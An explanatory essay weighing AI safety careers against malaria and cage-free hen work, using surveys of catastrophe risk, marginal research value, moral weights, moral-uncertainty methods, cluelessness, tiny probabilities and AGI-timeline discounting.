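People who lead AI safety organisations give some of the highest figures. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports answers from 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk. Their median estimate was a 25% chance that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future by 2100, and the mean was 34%. These estimates cover all causes, not only AI, and some respondents thought that losing control was much more likely than extinction. A commenter on the survey quoted AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess that an AI takeover would kill about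 half of the people then alive. Multiplying the 25% by eight billion would therefore overstate the expected deaths. The respondents had also already decided to devote their careers to the danger, and several commenters complained that the organisers had invited mainly one circle of thinkers.

Forecasters do agree that AI will probably cause serious harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees a 62% chance that an event involving AI will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm that is harder to count. These probabilities are reasons for governments to prepare, but they don't belong in the first row of the formula,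 because a million people are one eight-thousandth of humanity.

The format of the question also affects the answer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025) describes a 2023 survey in which the median respondent gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 when answering in percentages. When the institute asked for odds in the form "1 in X", the estimate was 750,000 times lower, or about 1 in 15 million. Few people have a stable opinion about probabilities this small, so a career calculation that uses their estimates is just as unstable.

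Forecasts of rapid progress deserve more weight than forecasts of slow progress, because AI has been advancing faster than expected. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On May 8, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model that had reached 3.1 hours.

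The same experts still expect AGI much later than the safety leaders do. Their median date is 2050, assuming it arrives this century, compared with 2033 for the leaders. A later date would give the student more time to do research, but it would give the rest of the field more time too. With AGI in 2050, the student would have about 20 working years instead of 3.6 and would do nine times as much research. If the whole field also did nine times as much, the student's share would be the same, and the first five inputs would give the same number of lives.

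### Why nobody has measured what research achieves

Researchers measured how many deaths bed nets prevent by giving nets to some villages and not others, then comparing the deaths in each group. Nobody can run such a trial for AI safety research, because there is only one world and the catastrophe the research is meant to prevent has not happened. If it never happens, people will still disagree about whether the research prevented it.

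Forecasts can't replace the missing experiment. If the field doubled its total effort between two surveys and this removed 5% of the risk, as the student assumed, a respondent who first answered 5% should then answer 4.75%. No survey could detect a change that small when groups of experts differ by a factor of a hundred. AI would also have become more powerful between the surveys, which might raise the risk by more than the research lowered it.

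Researchers can measure intermediate results, such as whether a technique finds a hidden objective in a test model. To estimate how many lives the technique would save, they would have to guess separately whether it will work on much more capable systems, whether companies will use it, and whether it addresses the failure that would otherwise cause a disaster.

The 5% seems to come from a 2022 comment on the only earlier career estimate that the student found. Someone choosing between AI safety and academia had made that estimate. They assumed that in the scenarios where safety work mattered, the research community had a 10% chance of averting disaster, and they divided this chance by the expected number of researchers. A commenter objected that this gives the average contribution, while someone deciding whether to join needs the marginal one.

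Suppose that 1,000 researchers have a 10% chance of averting disaster and 500 would have an 8% chance. The average researcher among the 1,000 adds 0.01 percentage points, but the second 500 add only 2 points in total, or 0.004 each. The commenter suggested considering the effect of doubling the field instead, and gave a 5 to 10% reduction from the next doubling as an example of what someone might believe. The estimate's author agreed and added a correction for which users estimate what would happen if the field were half as large. Four years later, someone else used the commenter's example as a default setting in a calculator.

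The 2022 estimate is now mainly of historical interest, because the field was then perhaps a third of its later size. Its conclusion was stronger than the student's. It held that only people with a rather specific set of confident beliefs could avoid finding AI safety tremendously valuable. Much of that value came from the enormous number of people who might live in the far future. One reader noted that counting those people makes nearly every attempt to protect the future look tremendously valuable, so it is not a reason to choose AI safety over preventing pandemics.

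The estimate did account well for the uneven distribution of researchers' output. A few researchers probably produce most of the field's results, so the typical researcher achieves much less than the average. If one researcher in a hundred produces 1,000 units and the others produce 1 each, the average is about 11 and the median is 1. A newcomer who has no idea how productive she will be should use 11 as her expected output. Once she has good evidence that she will not be the exception, she should use something close to 1, which lowers the estimated value of her career by about nine-tenths.

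Even the claim that each doubling removes the same share of the risk is an assumption. Another commenter pointed out that a brilliant researcher might be unable to make AI safe alone, but an organisation built around that person could. In that case, the next few people would achieve more than those before them. If the research works only on today's AI systems, a hundred doublings might not reduce the risk at all.

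### The chance of doing harm

The student's formula can't produce a negative number, so it leaves out the chance that safety research does harm. Readers called this its biggest omission. Safety research could speed up AI development or give decision-makers a false sense of security. It could also fix small failures that would otherwise have frightened governments into acting, or draw attention to dangerous discoveries because researchers like to publish.

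The estimate can easily include the chance that the work does harm. If the work could raise the risk by as much as it could lower it, a 10% chance of harm leaves 80% of the original value, because it cancels an equal part of the 90% chance of benefit. The student's expected 147 lives saved fall to 118. A 30% chance of harm leaves 59 and a 45% chance leaves 15. Above 50%, the career is expected to cause more deaths than it prevents.

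Higher stakes don't make a career worthwhile if it is more likely to do harm than good, because they multiply the harm too. With a 25% risk of catastrophe and 90 billion people at stake, a career with a 55% chance of doing harm loses about 5,500 lives in expectation. One reader therefore advised people not to enter the field until they can explain how past safety work did damage and how they will avoid doing the same. That standard is hard to meet because people still disagree about whether past work did damage. But an applicant can ask what a particular project might make worse, and the answer could change the estimate more than refining the other inputs would.

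In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that compares charitable projects across causes, released a model built to allow for failure and harm. A user supplies a range of plausible values for each input. The software draws a value from each range, determines at random whether the project succeeds, fails or backfires, and repeats this 150,000 times.

For a project on AI misalignment, the default settings gave about a 97% chance of no effect. Any effect had a 70% chance of being good and a 30% chance of being bad, and a bad effect was 30% as large as a good one. Out of 1,000 such projects, about 970 would have no effect, 21 would help and 9 would do harm. If each helpful project is worth 100 units, the helpful projects add 2,100 units and the harmful ones subtract 270, so the average across all 1,000 projects is 1.83 units.

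Someone who cares only about expected value would subtract 13% from the total for the harmful projects and accept the 970 that achieve nothing. People who especially dislike wasting effort or causing harm will judge the projects less favorably. One user found that the AI project had negative value under nearly all of Rethink Priorities' methods for including such attitudes.

The results were also unstable. When Rethink Priorities included a long future in the model, it needed billions of draws to determine whether the average was even positive, because 150,000 were too few. Most of the value came from rare draws in which humanity survives for a very long time and spreads quickly through space. Counting the far future therefore makes the estimate of AI safety's value much larger but also much less reliable.

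### Moral weights

Animal campaigners can use these estimates only if they can compare hens with people. That takes a moral weight, a number that states how much a year of an animal's suffering counts compared with a year of a person's. Rethink Priorities multiplies the probability that the animal can feel anything by its welfare range, which is the gap between the best and worst its life can feel, assuming it does feel, as a fraction of the same gap for a human. In 2023 the organisation's researchers put the probability at about 90% for hens and the welfare range at 0.29 on average, which gives a moral weight of about 0.26. They also tried a much lower welfare range of 0.01 to 0.04, which gives a weight of about 0.02.

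Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* keeps the probability that an animal feels pain separate from how much pain it would feel, for people who dislike risk. Helping a chicken has the same expected value whether the chicken has a 50% chance of feeling pain as fully as a person does, and otherwise feels none, or certainly feels half as much. But in the first case the help may do no good, while in the second it is certain to do some.

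The campaigner also needs to know how many hens his work helps. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* uses an estimate of about 10 hens per dollar, with a range of 3.6 to 29. The researchers combined two figures for The Humane League's campaigns. Animal Charity Evaluators had estimated 11 hens per dollar. The League's own report gave 2, but didn't account for how many years sooner a change happens because of the campaigns. To correct for this, the researchers multiplied the 2 by between 6 and 15. They then cut the result by 70%, which they called a rough guess, because the next dollar probably achieves less than past ones did. A reader pointed out that Animal Charity Evaluators' figure is also an average of past spending, so it should be reduced too.

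Suppose, using two invented numbers, that the campaigner does as much good in a year as a $100,000 donation to these campaigns, and that leaving a cage spares a hen the equivalent of a tenth of a year of suffering. He then helps a million hens and prevents 100,000 years of suffering. If a hen's year has a weight of 0.26, that equals 26,000 human years, or about 450 lives if a saved child lives another 58 years, as the student assumed. With the student's other inputs, an average AI safety researcher saves 87 lives a year if only people alive now count, and 970 if future people count too.

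| One year of work | Equivalent in human lives |
|---|---|
| AI safety, counting future people | 970 |
| Hen campaign, weight of 0.26 | 450 |
| AI safety, counting only people alive now | 87 |
| Hen campaign, weight of 0.02 | 34 |

If the campaigner accepts the higher weight and counts only those alive now, he does five times as much good by staying as by moving to AI safety. With the lower weight, he does more good in AI safety, whether or not he counts future people. He can't settle which job does more good from facts about eggs and AI alone, because the answer also depends on which weight he accepts.

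Rethink Priorities made a similar comparison for money in 2023. It considered hypothetical projects to reduce existential risk and counted only people who live within the next 120 to 180 years. It measured each reduction in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

| Project | Healthy human years gained per $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Cage-free campaigns, higher weight | 1,132 |
| Risk project, 7.2 basis points per $1 billion | 844 |
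| Risk project, 1.6 basis points per $1 billion | 188 |
| Cage-free campaigns, lower weight | 73 |
| Bed nets from the Against Malaria Foundation | 19 |
| Risk project, 0.2 basis points per $1 billion | 13 |

The Pennsylvania student's inputs fall in the middle of this range. If a year of research costs $200,000, which is also an invented figure, $1 billion buys 5,000 years of research and reduces the risk by about 1.6 basis points. By the researchers' numbers, that is ten times as good as bed nets and a sixth as good as cage-free campaigns at the higher weight. Both calculations start from somebody's guess about how much risk a given effort removes, so their agreement is not independent support for either. The researchers treated projects within a factor of ten of each other as roughly equal.

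The weights are even harder to settle for small animals. The researchers gave shrimps a 40% chance of being sentient and an average welfare range of 0.44. One critic would prefer to use neuron counts, and a shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a person. The critic found that dividing an animal's neuron count by a human's and raising the result to the power 0.188 roughly reproduces Rethink Priorities' published weights. This gives 0.07 for a shrimp. Someone who thinks the capacity to suffer rises in proportion to the number of neurons would use 0.000001. No experiment has settled which power is right, and shrimps are so numerous that the choice can make them either the most important farmed animals or almost irrelevant.

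### A fund that acts on the numbers

In May 2026 Rethink Priorities began to allocate real money with a new version of its model. The model estimates how much good the next dollar would do in each of several funds, scores the funds under 14 worldviews, and combines the scores. By one reader's count, the first version allocated 46% to animal welfare. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* attributes this large share to the number of animals, the low cost of helping each one, and effects that are easier to observe than reductions in the risk of catastrophe. It adds that because much AI work is speculative, even slight aversion to risk is enough to keep the model from putting everything into AI.

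The reader thought that 46% was too much, given how fast AI was advancing. Rethink Priorities answered that it had already cut the estimated value of work outside AI by 40%, a figure based on informal conversations with several people. It reported that even a cut of 90% would not send much more money to AI. This is because some of the worldviews avoid long shots whatever the alternatives are worth, and each fund does less good per dollar as it grows. Expected value therefore only partly determines the fund's split, and someone who wants to maximise it could reasonably choose a very different split.

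Another reader worried that many of the researchers had backgrounds in animal welfare or catastrophic risk and few in global health. Rethink Priorities replied that the project's leader had started in global health research, that no organisation in effective altruism is unbiased on this question, and that it publishes its assumptions so that critics can challenge them one by one. Publishing them makes it possible to find mistakes, as happened with the student's 0.75%. It is less useful against a shared bias, because a guess about hens or the effect of research can be biased without anyone being able to show that it is wrong.

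## What uncertainty about values and distant effects implies

Nobody can tell the malaria manager for certain how much future people count, or whether saving humanity would turn out well in the very long run. People use this uncertainty to argue for all three positions. Uncertainty about moral views can favour either AI safety or spreading effort across causes, depending on how a person combines the views. Uncertainty about distant effects is often a reason to prefer work with near and visible results, although the distant effects of that work are uncertain too. Someone who mainly fears a terrible outcome for the world often has reason to work on preventing catastrophes, while someone who mainly fears having achieved nothing has reason to stay in their current field.

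### Weighing moral views by their stakes

Some philosophers think people should handle moral uncertainty, or not knowing which moral view is right, much as they might handle uncertainty about rain, by weighing the chance of rain against the nuisance of carrying a coat. The standard book on this method is *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord. An action's *choiceworthiness* is the strength of the moral reasons for it according to a given view. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, a person multiplies each action's choiceworthiness on each view by the probability that the view is right, adds up the results for each action, and picks the action with the highest total.

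Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) point out in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the simpler rule of following whichever view seems most likely ignores the stakes. Under that rule, someone who is 51% sure that an action is slightly good and 49% sure that it is appalling would have to go ahead with it.

Suppose the malaria manager thinks it 60% likely that only people alive now count, and 40% likely that future people count too (these percentages are invented). She could also work on preventing pandemics, which would help both present and future people.

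| Job | Score if only people alive now count (60%) | Score if future people count too (40%) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Pandemic prevention | 8 | 60 | 28.8 |
| AI safety | 2 | 100 | 41.2 |

AI safety wins, although it has the lowest score on the view she finds more likely. If the scores in the future-people column were a thousand times larger, AI safety would win unless she gave the view in that column a probability below about 1 in 6,700. Philosophers call this problem *fanaticism*, because a view she finds barely credible decides her choice once its stakes are large enough.

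Fanaticism can also count against AI safety. Suppose she moves 5 percentage points of probability from the view that only people alive now count to a view on which humanity's survival would be a disaster, because people would take factory farming to other planets. On that view, AI safety scores −1,000, pandemic prevention −600 and malaria work 0. If the scores under the other views stay at their original values, the totals are −8.9 for AI safety, −1.6 for pandemic prevention and 9.5 for malaria work, so she should stay.

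The method also needs a common scale, and neither view provides one. The table assumes that a point in one column is worth a point in the other. If she instead rescales each column so that its worst job scores 0 and its best scores 1, pandemic prevention has the highest total at 0.67, followed by malaria at 0.60 and AI safety at 0.40. Making the stakes for future people a thousand times larger no longer changes these totals.

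### Giving each view a share

Other philosophers would give each view limited influence over the decision. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, imagine a parliament whose delegates represent moral views in proportion to their probability. They favour a voting rule under which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In the manager's parliament, 60 delegates would vote for malaria and 40 for AI safety, so she would hold a lottery with a 60% chance of malaria and a 40% chance of AI safety. By the scores in the table, this lottery is worth 6.8 to the delegates for people alive now and 46 to the delegates for future people. Pandemic prevention is worth 8 to the first group and 60 to the second, so both would do better by agreeing on it before the vote.

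Greaves and Cotton-Barratt get the same result from bargaining theory. For each view, they calculate an option's gain, which is how much better it scores than the outcome if bargaining failed. They raise each gain to the power of that view's probability, multiply the results, and choose the option with the largest product. Suppose failure would leave each view with its lowest score, 2 for people alive now and 10 for future people. Malaria work then has zero gain on one view and AI safety has zero gain on the other, so both products are zero. Pandemic prevention has gains of 6 and 50, so its product is 6^0.6 × 50^0.4, or about 14.

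Multiplying the future-people scores by a thousand would raise every product by the same factor, so the choice would not change. If the manager gave the future-people view a probability of only 1%, the best bargain would be a lottery with a 96% chance of malaria work and a 4% chance of pandemic prevention. Even at that probability, she would still choose AI safety if she used the larger scores and maximized expected choiceworthiness.

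Bargaining also has problems. Its result depends on what would happen if the parties failed to agree, and there is no fact about that, because moral views don't negotiate. If malaria and AI safety were her only options, the best bargain would be a lottery with a 60% chance of working on malaria, and few people would choose a career that way. In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness. That version puts the views on a common scale based on the structure of their scores, as the rescaling from 0 to 1 does. When the paper was published, they called it an open question whether bargaining is worse.

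People can divide money more easily than a career. Lloyd (2022), in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, describes a banker who is 60% confident in a view that favours global health charities and 40% confident in one that favours helping future generations. On each view, a dollar to the favoured cause does five times as much good as a dollar to the other. Giving everything to health has an expected score of 340, compared with 308 for a 60/40 split, so anyone maximising expected choiceworthiness would give it all to health. Lloyd thinks the banker should split the money. He imagines two people, one owning 60% of it and holding the first view, the other owning 40% and holding the second, who can spend their shares or trade with each other. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, note that philanthropists already distribute billions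 of dollars in roughly this way.

Trade becomes useful when someone has both time and money to give. If future generations mostly need the manager's work and people alive now mostly need her money, she could work on AI safety and donate to malaria charities. But she would have to donate about $50,000 a year to make up for the 10 lives a year that she would save by staying. Lloyd considers a similar case where a career can't be split and the owner of the larger share might refuse the deal. Both owners might then prefer a well-paid job in another field, with the income divided between their causes.

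These methods favour spreading resources, but they don't imply that every individual should stay. If the manager thinks too few people in her community act on a credible view, she can correct the balance by devoting her whole career to acting on it.

### When nobody can judge the long-run effects

*Cluelessness* means having no good grounds to say whether an action's total long-run effects are good or bad. Some cases are easy to dismiss. A child helped after falling off a skateboard might grow up to be a tyrant, but she might equally grow up to stop one, so the two possibilities cancel out. Cases are difficult when there are real reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. For example, bed nets save children, which may increase the population. A larger population might speed up economic growth, or it might exhaust resources and destabilise governments.

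One person who had worked only on AI safety for two years came to think this kind of uncertainty undermines the case for the work. If AI safety research helps humanity survive, it may also help people spread factory farming through space or run computer simulations full of suffering. People already slaughter an estimated 100 billion animals a year. Even a 10% chance that they would do so on a vastly larger scale makes the value of survival unclear, especially to someone who cares only about reducing suffering. Well-intentioned work can also do harm much sooner. Coefficient Giving gave OpenAI millions of dollars early on, which may have made extinction more likely.

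The writer concluded that nobody knows whether AI safety is good or bad, and proposed diversifying. People could do work that supports many causes, such as research into priorities, or earn to give and adjust their donations as they learn more. They could also specialise in one cause as part of a community that covers several.

A commenter noticed that the argument mixed two positions. Someone who thinks AI safety is slightly more likely to help than to harm can reasonably include it in a portfolio, but someone who is clueless about it can't, because she has no more reason to support the work than to oppose it. The writer admitted to being clueless and replied that this favours work with short chains of cause and effect, such as caring for family or nearby animals, because less can go wrong. But the writer conceded that even small acts of kindness have distant effects, and that if people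 are clueless about everything, nobody can do good by the standard of total consequences. Anyone who favours short chains therefore needs a reason to set the distant effects aside.

Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to provide one in *Bracketing Cluelessness*. They compare donating to a charity that provides malaria nets with donating to one that grants wishes to very ill children. In their example, the nets do 10 units of good for a child and the wish does 1. The future is worth 50 units if resources last and −100 if they run out. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish, but it could be anywhere from 30% to 80% if she pays for the nets, because nobody knows how saving lives affects resources.

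The wish is worth 6 units in total, while the nets are worth anything from −60 to 15. The donor can't say which is better, even though the nets do far more for the children themselves. So cluelessness is a problem for malaria work as well as AI safety, and it doesn't favour staying unless she adds another rule. Kollin and colleagues propose a rule called *bracketing*, which is to set aside the effects she is clueless about and decide on the rest. The nets are then worth 10 units and the wish 1. They think bracketing generally favours helping people in the near term, because we are usually more clueless about the far future.

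Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill had already defended work for the far future against this kind of doubt. In a 2021 passage that Kollin and colleagues quote, the two write that they think no reasonable range of estimates would include one as low as 0.001 lives saved per $100 spent on reducing AI risk. That is $100,000 per life, about twenty times GiveWell's cost per life saved, so they would need a much higher minimum estimate to show that AI safety saves more lives per dollar than bed nets.

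Kollin and colleagues think even this claim is overconfident. People may know that extinction would be bad without knowing which actions make it less likely. Cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and make a first strike more likely, and research on new pathogens could help someone build a biological weapon. Nobody can list all the ways such efforts might backfire, which makes their effects even harder to quantify.

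A shorter essay by one of the paper's authors, also called *Bracketing cluelessness*, drew the important objection that AI might soon kill many of the children who sleep under bed nets, so ignoring the far future isn't enough to exclude AI risk from consideration. The reply was that someone also has to show that a particular project lowers that risk and does more good than the best near-term work, including work for animals.

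Under bracketing, the malaria manager needs good reason to think that the job on offer makes AI less likely to kill people alive today, but she doesn't need to know how the next million years will go. If she has that reason and expects to save more lives than she would by staying, she can accept bracketing and still move. If she can't tell whether the job lowers or raises the risk, bracketing implies that she should stay.

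Bracketing helps the animal campaigner less. Eating less meat spares farmed animals, but it may also leave more land for wild animals, whose lives may be mostly suffering. Someone who is clueless about the combined effect could set aside the wild animals and favour the change, or set aside the farmed animals and oppose it. Bracketing doesn't determine which to choose. Campaigns against cages mostly change how hens live, not how many there are, so this problem should affect them less. They could still affect wild animals by changing how much land farms use.

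The theory is also new and incomplete. It can rank one action above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first. Its proponents argue that people can live with such cycles. They also cannot satisfactorily explain when someone should gather information before deciding. One reader worried that people who bracket would avoid the most important uncertain problems and so never learn how to solve them. That is a serious drawback for a community, which might want a few people to investigate AI safety because nobody knows whether it works.

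### Risk to the world and risk of having made no difference

A risk-averse person prefers $100 for certain to an even chance of $50 or $150. An altruist might be averse to risk in how well the world goes or in how much good she herself does. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) argues that people often confuse the two. In its example, Evie has $1,000 to donate and accepts that preventing extinction has the highest expected value. She gives to a health charity anyway, because her money would almost certainly make no difference to whether humanity survives.

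This doesn't make the world any safer, though Evie might think of it as caution. Someone who is cautious about how the world goes worries most about the worst outcomes, which is often a reason to work on preventing catastrophes. Greaves and colleagues note that this kind of caution can also count against that work. It would if a surviving humanity might create something worse than extinction.

One example shows how caution about one's own contribution can lead someone to make a choice that is worse for the world. A person must choose between a steady job and a gamble, and a coin flip determines how things turn out. The numbers represent how good the world would be.

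| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| She does nothing | 10 | 0 |
| She takes the steady job | 20 | 10 |
| She takes the gamble | 10 | 22 |

The steady job always adds 10 units, while the gamble adds either nothing or 22. Suppose she is risk-averse about her own contribution and values it by its square root. The steady job is then worth 3.2 to her and the gamble 2.3 on average, so she takes the steady job. But the world has an even chance of ending up with 10 or 20 units if she takes the steady job, and 10 or 22 if she takes the gamble, so anyone who cared only about the world would take the gamble, however cautious they were.

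The damage can be greater when many people think this way. Greaves and colleagues use an example with two people, but the same reasoning works for a hundred. Suppose each of them can either stay in a job that saves 2 lives for certain or work on a different one of a hundred research ideas. Exactly one idea will work, saving 300 lives, but nobody knows which. Each person who moved would save 3 lives in expectation, but would have a 99% chance of saving nobody. If they all stay to avoid that risk, they save 200 lives, whereas they would certainly have saved 300 if they had all moved.

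Unlike the projects in the example, real AI safety projects may all fail together, either because AI turns out to be harmless or because nobody can control it, so moving everyone into AI safety wouldn't guarantee success. A community could reasonably want to avoid having all its work come to nothing. This wouldn't repeat the mistake in the example, because the community would be considering what its members achieve together. But Greaves and colleagues question why a group should count only its own members' efforts instead of everyone's. Counting everyone's would lead back to caring about how the world goes.

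Some people mind unknown odds more than long ones. Trials show roughly how many deaths bed nets prevent, while the odds in AI safety are largely guesswork. Greaves and colleagues show that this aversion can backfire too. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Two people each choose an urn, and then one ball is drawn from each urn. The first person wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the second wins if the ball from his is red. A win saves 10 lives with the known urn and 11 with the unknown one. If both choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, and they save 11 lives. If both choose the known urn because they prefer known odds, exactly one still wins, but they save only 10.

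People may still want to know that their own lives made a difference. Greaves and colleagues don't call this wrong, but they find it odd to seek meaning in helping others by choosing work that helps them less. The manager can test her motives by imagining that an equally good colleague would take whichever job she didn't. If she cares only about the results, she should be indifferent between the two jobs. If she would still want the malaria job, so that she could see the lives she saved, she has a personal reason for staying and shouldn't mistake it for caution about what happens to the world.

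### Small chances of vast value

Some critics think people should ignore very small probabilities. Suppose a stranger asks for your wallet and promises to use magic powers to save a trillion trillion lives in return. You think he is almost certainly lying, but if he promises enough lives, the expected value of handing over your wallet will exceed that of any ordinary donation. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. If people acted on that calculation, anyone could control them by naming a large enough number. Bradley Monton argued in 2019 that an altruist need not maximise expected value in such cases, because her sacrifice will almost certainly achieve nothing. This objection might seem to apply to the student in the earlier estimate, whose career has about a 1 in 54 million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

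But ignoring small probabilities has unpleasant results too. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that every theory must have at least one of three unpleasant results. Suppose somebody is certain to save 100 lives and can trade this for a 99% chance of saving 1,000. That seems a good trade, as does each later one that multiplies the lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. After 2,000 trades, she has about a 1 in 500 million chance of saving an unimaginable number of people, and will almost certainly save nobody. She can accept that result, which Beckstead and Thomas call *reckless*. She can refuse one of the trades, which is *timid*, because it means giving up a gain, however large, to avoid a slightly higher risk. Or she can approve of every trade and still prefer her starting point, but then she has to deny that if A is better than B and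 B is better than C, A must be better than C.

Francis's *Summary* of the paper gives everyday examples of timidity and recklessness. It would be timid to let yourself run out of toilet paper because a car might kill you on the way to the shops, and reckless to borrow £20,000 from a loan shark to help pay for a party celebrating a lottery win that hasn't happened yet.

Someone who ignores small probabilities may also see no reason to take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a life, even when taking it has no downside, because she treats that chance as zero. Kollin and colleagues mention that versions of this approach can favour an option that never turns out better than the alternative and sometimes turns out worse. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's paper *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, the case for helping the far future can survive even if people ignore small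 probabilities.

For someone choosing a career, the best reply is that the tiny probability is her share of a much larger one. By the student's inputs, doubling the field's total research would lower the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 2,700. That would take nearly 9,000 careers like the student's, each lowering the risk by about 1 in 24 million on average. If all of those people ignored probabilities below one in a million, none of them would join, and they would give up the entire 1 in 2,700 reduction in risk. Greaves and colleagues make the related point that extinction itself need not be improbable, even though Evie's donation has only a tiny chance of preventing it.

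This reply doesn't work for the mugger, because there is no good evidence that even a million people paying him would save anyone. AI safety is somewhere between the two. Experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century far above one in a million, but the 5% reduction from doubling the research is a guess. A person who finds that guess credible shouldn't dismiss the work because her own share is small. If she suspects the true figure is close to zero, a larger number of future people is a poor reason to change her mind, because it has no bearing on whether the research works.

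## How powerful AI would change the value of health and animal work

The estimates so far have mostly treated malaria and factory farming as problems that will last for decades. If transformative AI arrives within about five years, these problems may not last that long. AI could kill the children whom bed nets save, or it could wipe out malaria and make farmed meat obsolete. Some people conclude that work on health and animals is already close to pointless. Others think the work needs to change, and that AI makes parts of it more valuable.

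### Three futures

Suppose three people each finish a piece of work this month. The malaria manager hands out nets that save a child, who can expect to live another 58 years. The animal campaigner wins a company's pledge to stop caging hens in three years, ten years earlier than it otherwise would have. His colleague founds an advocacy movement that will need ten years to win its first law. The table shows what each achieves if AI kills everyone in five years, if AI ends poverty and factory farming in five years, or if the world changes slowly.

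| | AI catastrophe | AI ends poverty and factory farming | Slow change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets | 5 more years of life | 58 years or more, in a richer world | 58 more years of life |
| Cage-free pledge | 2 years without cages | 2 years without cages | 10 years without cages |
| Advocacy movement | Nothing | Nothing, unless it influenced how AI treats animals | A law, after ten years |

The nets do well in two of the three futures because they work quickly and their result lasts. GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation*, a page about grants for nets in four African countries, estimates that a net gives effective protection for 1.2 to 1.6 years. That protection is delivered long before the five years are up, and a child it saves can benefit from whatever AI brings. The pledge loses most of its value in both fast futures, because three of the five years pass before any hen leaves a cage.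 The movement is the riskiest of the three, but it is also the only one that might affect what AI does to animals.

### Discounting benefits by when they arrive

In *Neartermists should consider AGI timelines in their spending* (2022), Tristan Cook proposed multiplying each year's benefits by the probability that AGI has not yet arrived. A slightly more general version is:

V = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + b₃s₃ + …

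The expected value of a programme is V = b₁s₁ + b₂s₂ + …, with one term for each year. The good it would do in the first year if the world carried on as it is is b₁, and s₁ is the probability that AI has not cancelled that benefit by then. Different events cancel different benefits. A catastrophe could cancel the benefit of saving a child from malaria by cutting the child's life short, but a later cure for malaria would not cancel it. A cage-free pledge would stop mattering if everyone died or if people stopped farming hens.

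Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI kills everyone ten years from now. The child's expected years of life would fall by 8%, from 58 to 53.2 (the first 10 years plus 90% of the other 48). At $5,000 per life saved, a year of life would then cost $94 instead of $86. The standard for health grants in Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) is about $100 per year of healthy life saved, so the nets would still meet it.

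AI might also lengthen the lives of children saved by bed nets, as a commenter on *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* (2022) pointed out. A 5% chance of living to 500 would add about 22 expected years to a child's life, far more than the risk of catastrophe takes away. But this is a poor reason to prefer nets to AI safety, because preventing a catastrophe would preserve the same chance for eight billion people.

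Timelines matter much more for programmes that raise incomes slowly. Deworming is the standard example, since most of its estimated value comes from children earning more over decades of adult life. In 2022 GiveWell discounted future income by 4% a year, including 1.4 percentage points for unforeseeable upheavals. *GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines* argued that one well-known forecast, an even chance of transformative AI by 2040, implied 3.8 points for AI alone. A total rate of 7% would cut the estimated value of deworming by about 45%. Another reason for doubt, given in *Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health*, is that a small rise in someone's future wages will matter much less if AI goes well and economies grow extremely fast.

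GiveWell did not discount the lives themselves, according to a passage quoted in *GiveWell misuses discount rates*. Sanjay Joshi of the charity research group SoGive objected that GiveWell applied the risk of catastrophe inconsistently across outcomes. He has a point, since a catastrophe would end lives as well as wages. But the calculation above suggests that correcting this would only slightly change the case for nets.

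For the animal case, suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that AI makes the pledge irrelevant, or about a 50% chance within seven years. The company keeps a million hens, so without AI the pledge would give 10 million hen-years outside cages over ten years. The pledge starts in the fourth year from now, when s, the chance that it still matters, is 0.9⁴, or 0.66. By the pledge's tenth year, s has fallen to 0.25. Multiplying each year's million hen-years by s and adding up the ten years gives an expected 4.3 million hen-years.

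| When the hens leave their cages | Expected hen-years outside cages |
|---|---|
| At once | 5.9 million |
| After 3 years | 4.3 million |
| After 10 years | 2.0 million |

A campaigner who persuades the company to act at once does 37% more good than one who accepts a three-year deadline. In the earlier estimate, the campaigner's work was worth 450 human lives a year at the higher moral weight for hens. If all the benefits are delayed by three years, its value falls to about 190 lives a year. That is still about twice the 87 lives for an average AI safety researcher when only people alive now count.

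### Whether short timelines make other work pointless

One group of researchers examined three reasons for thinking that AI makes work on other causes almost useless. The first is that well-behaved AI will soon solve these problems better than people can. The researchers replied that saving lives in the five years before then is still worthwhile, and that intelligence alone does not remove every obstacle. Excellent HIV drugs already exist, for example, but political decisions in the United States have cut off the money and clinics that delivered them, which is estimated to cause 14 million deaths by 2030. The researchers also thought it matters who else will use AI, because meat companies will use it to lower their costs and defend their business, while nobody is trying to help malaria survive.

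People also argue that nothing else matters if AI is likely to kill everyone. The researchers compared this with nuclear war, which would also make most other work worthless, though few people think everyone should stop their other work to prevent it. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% should still expect health and animal work to matter in the other 90% of cases.

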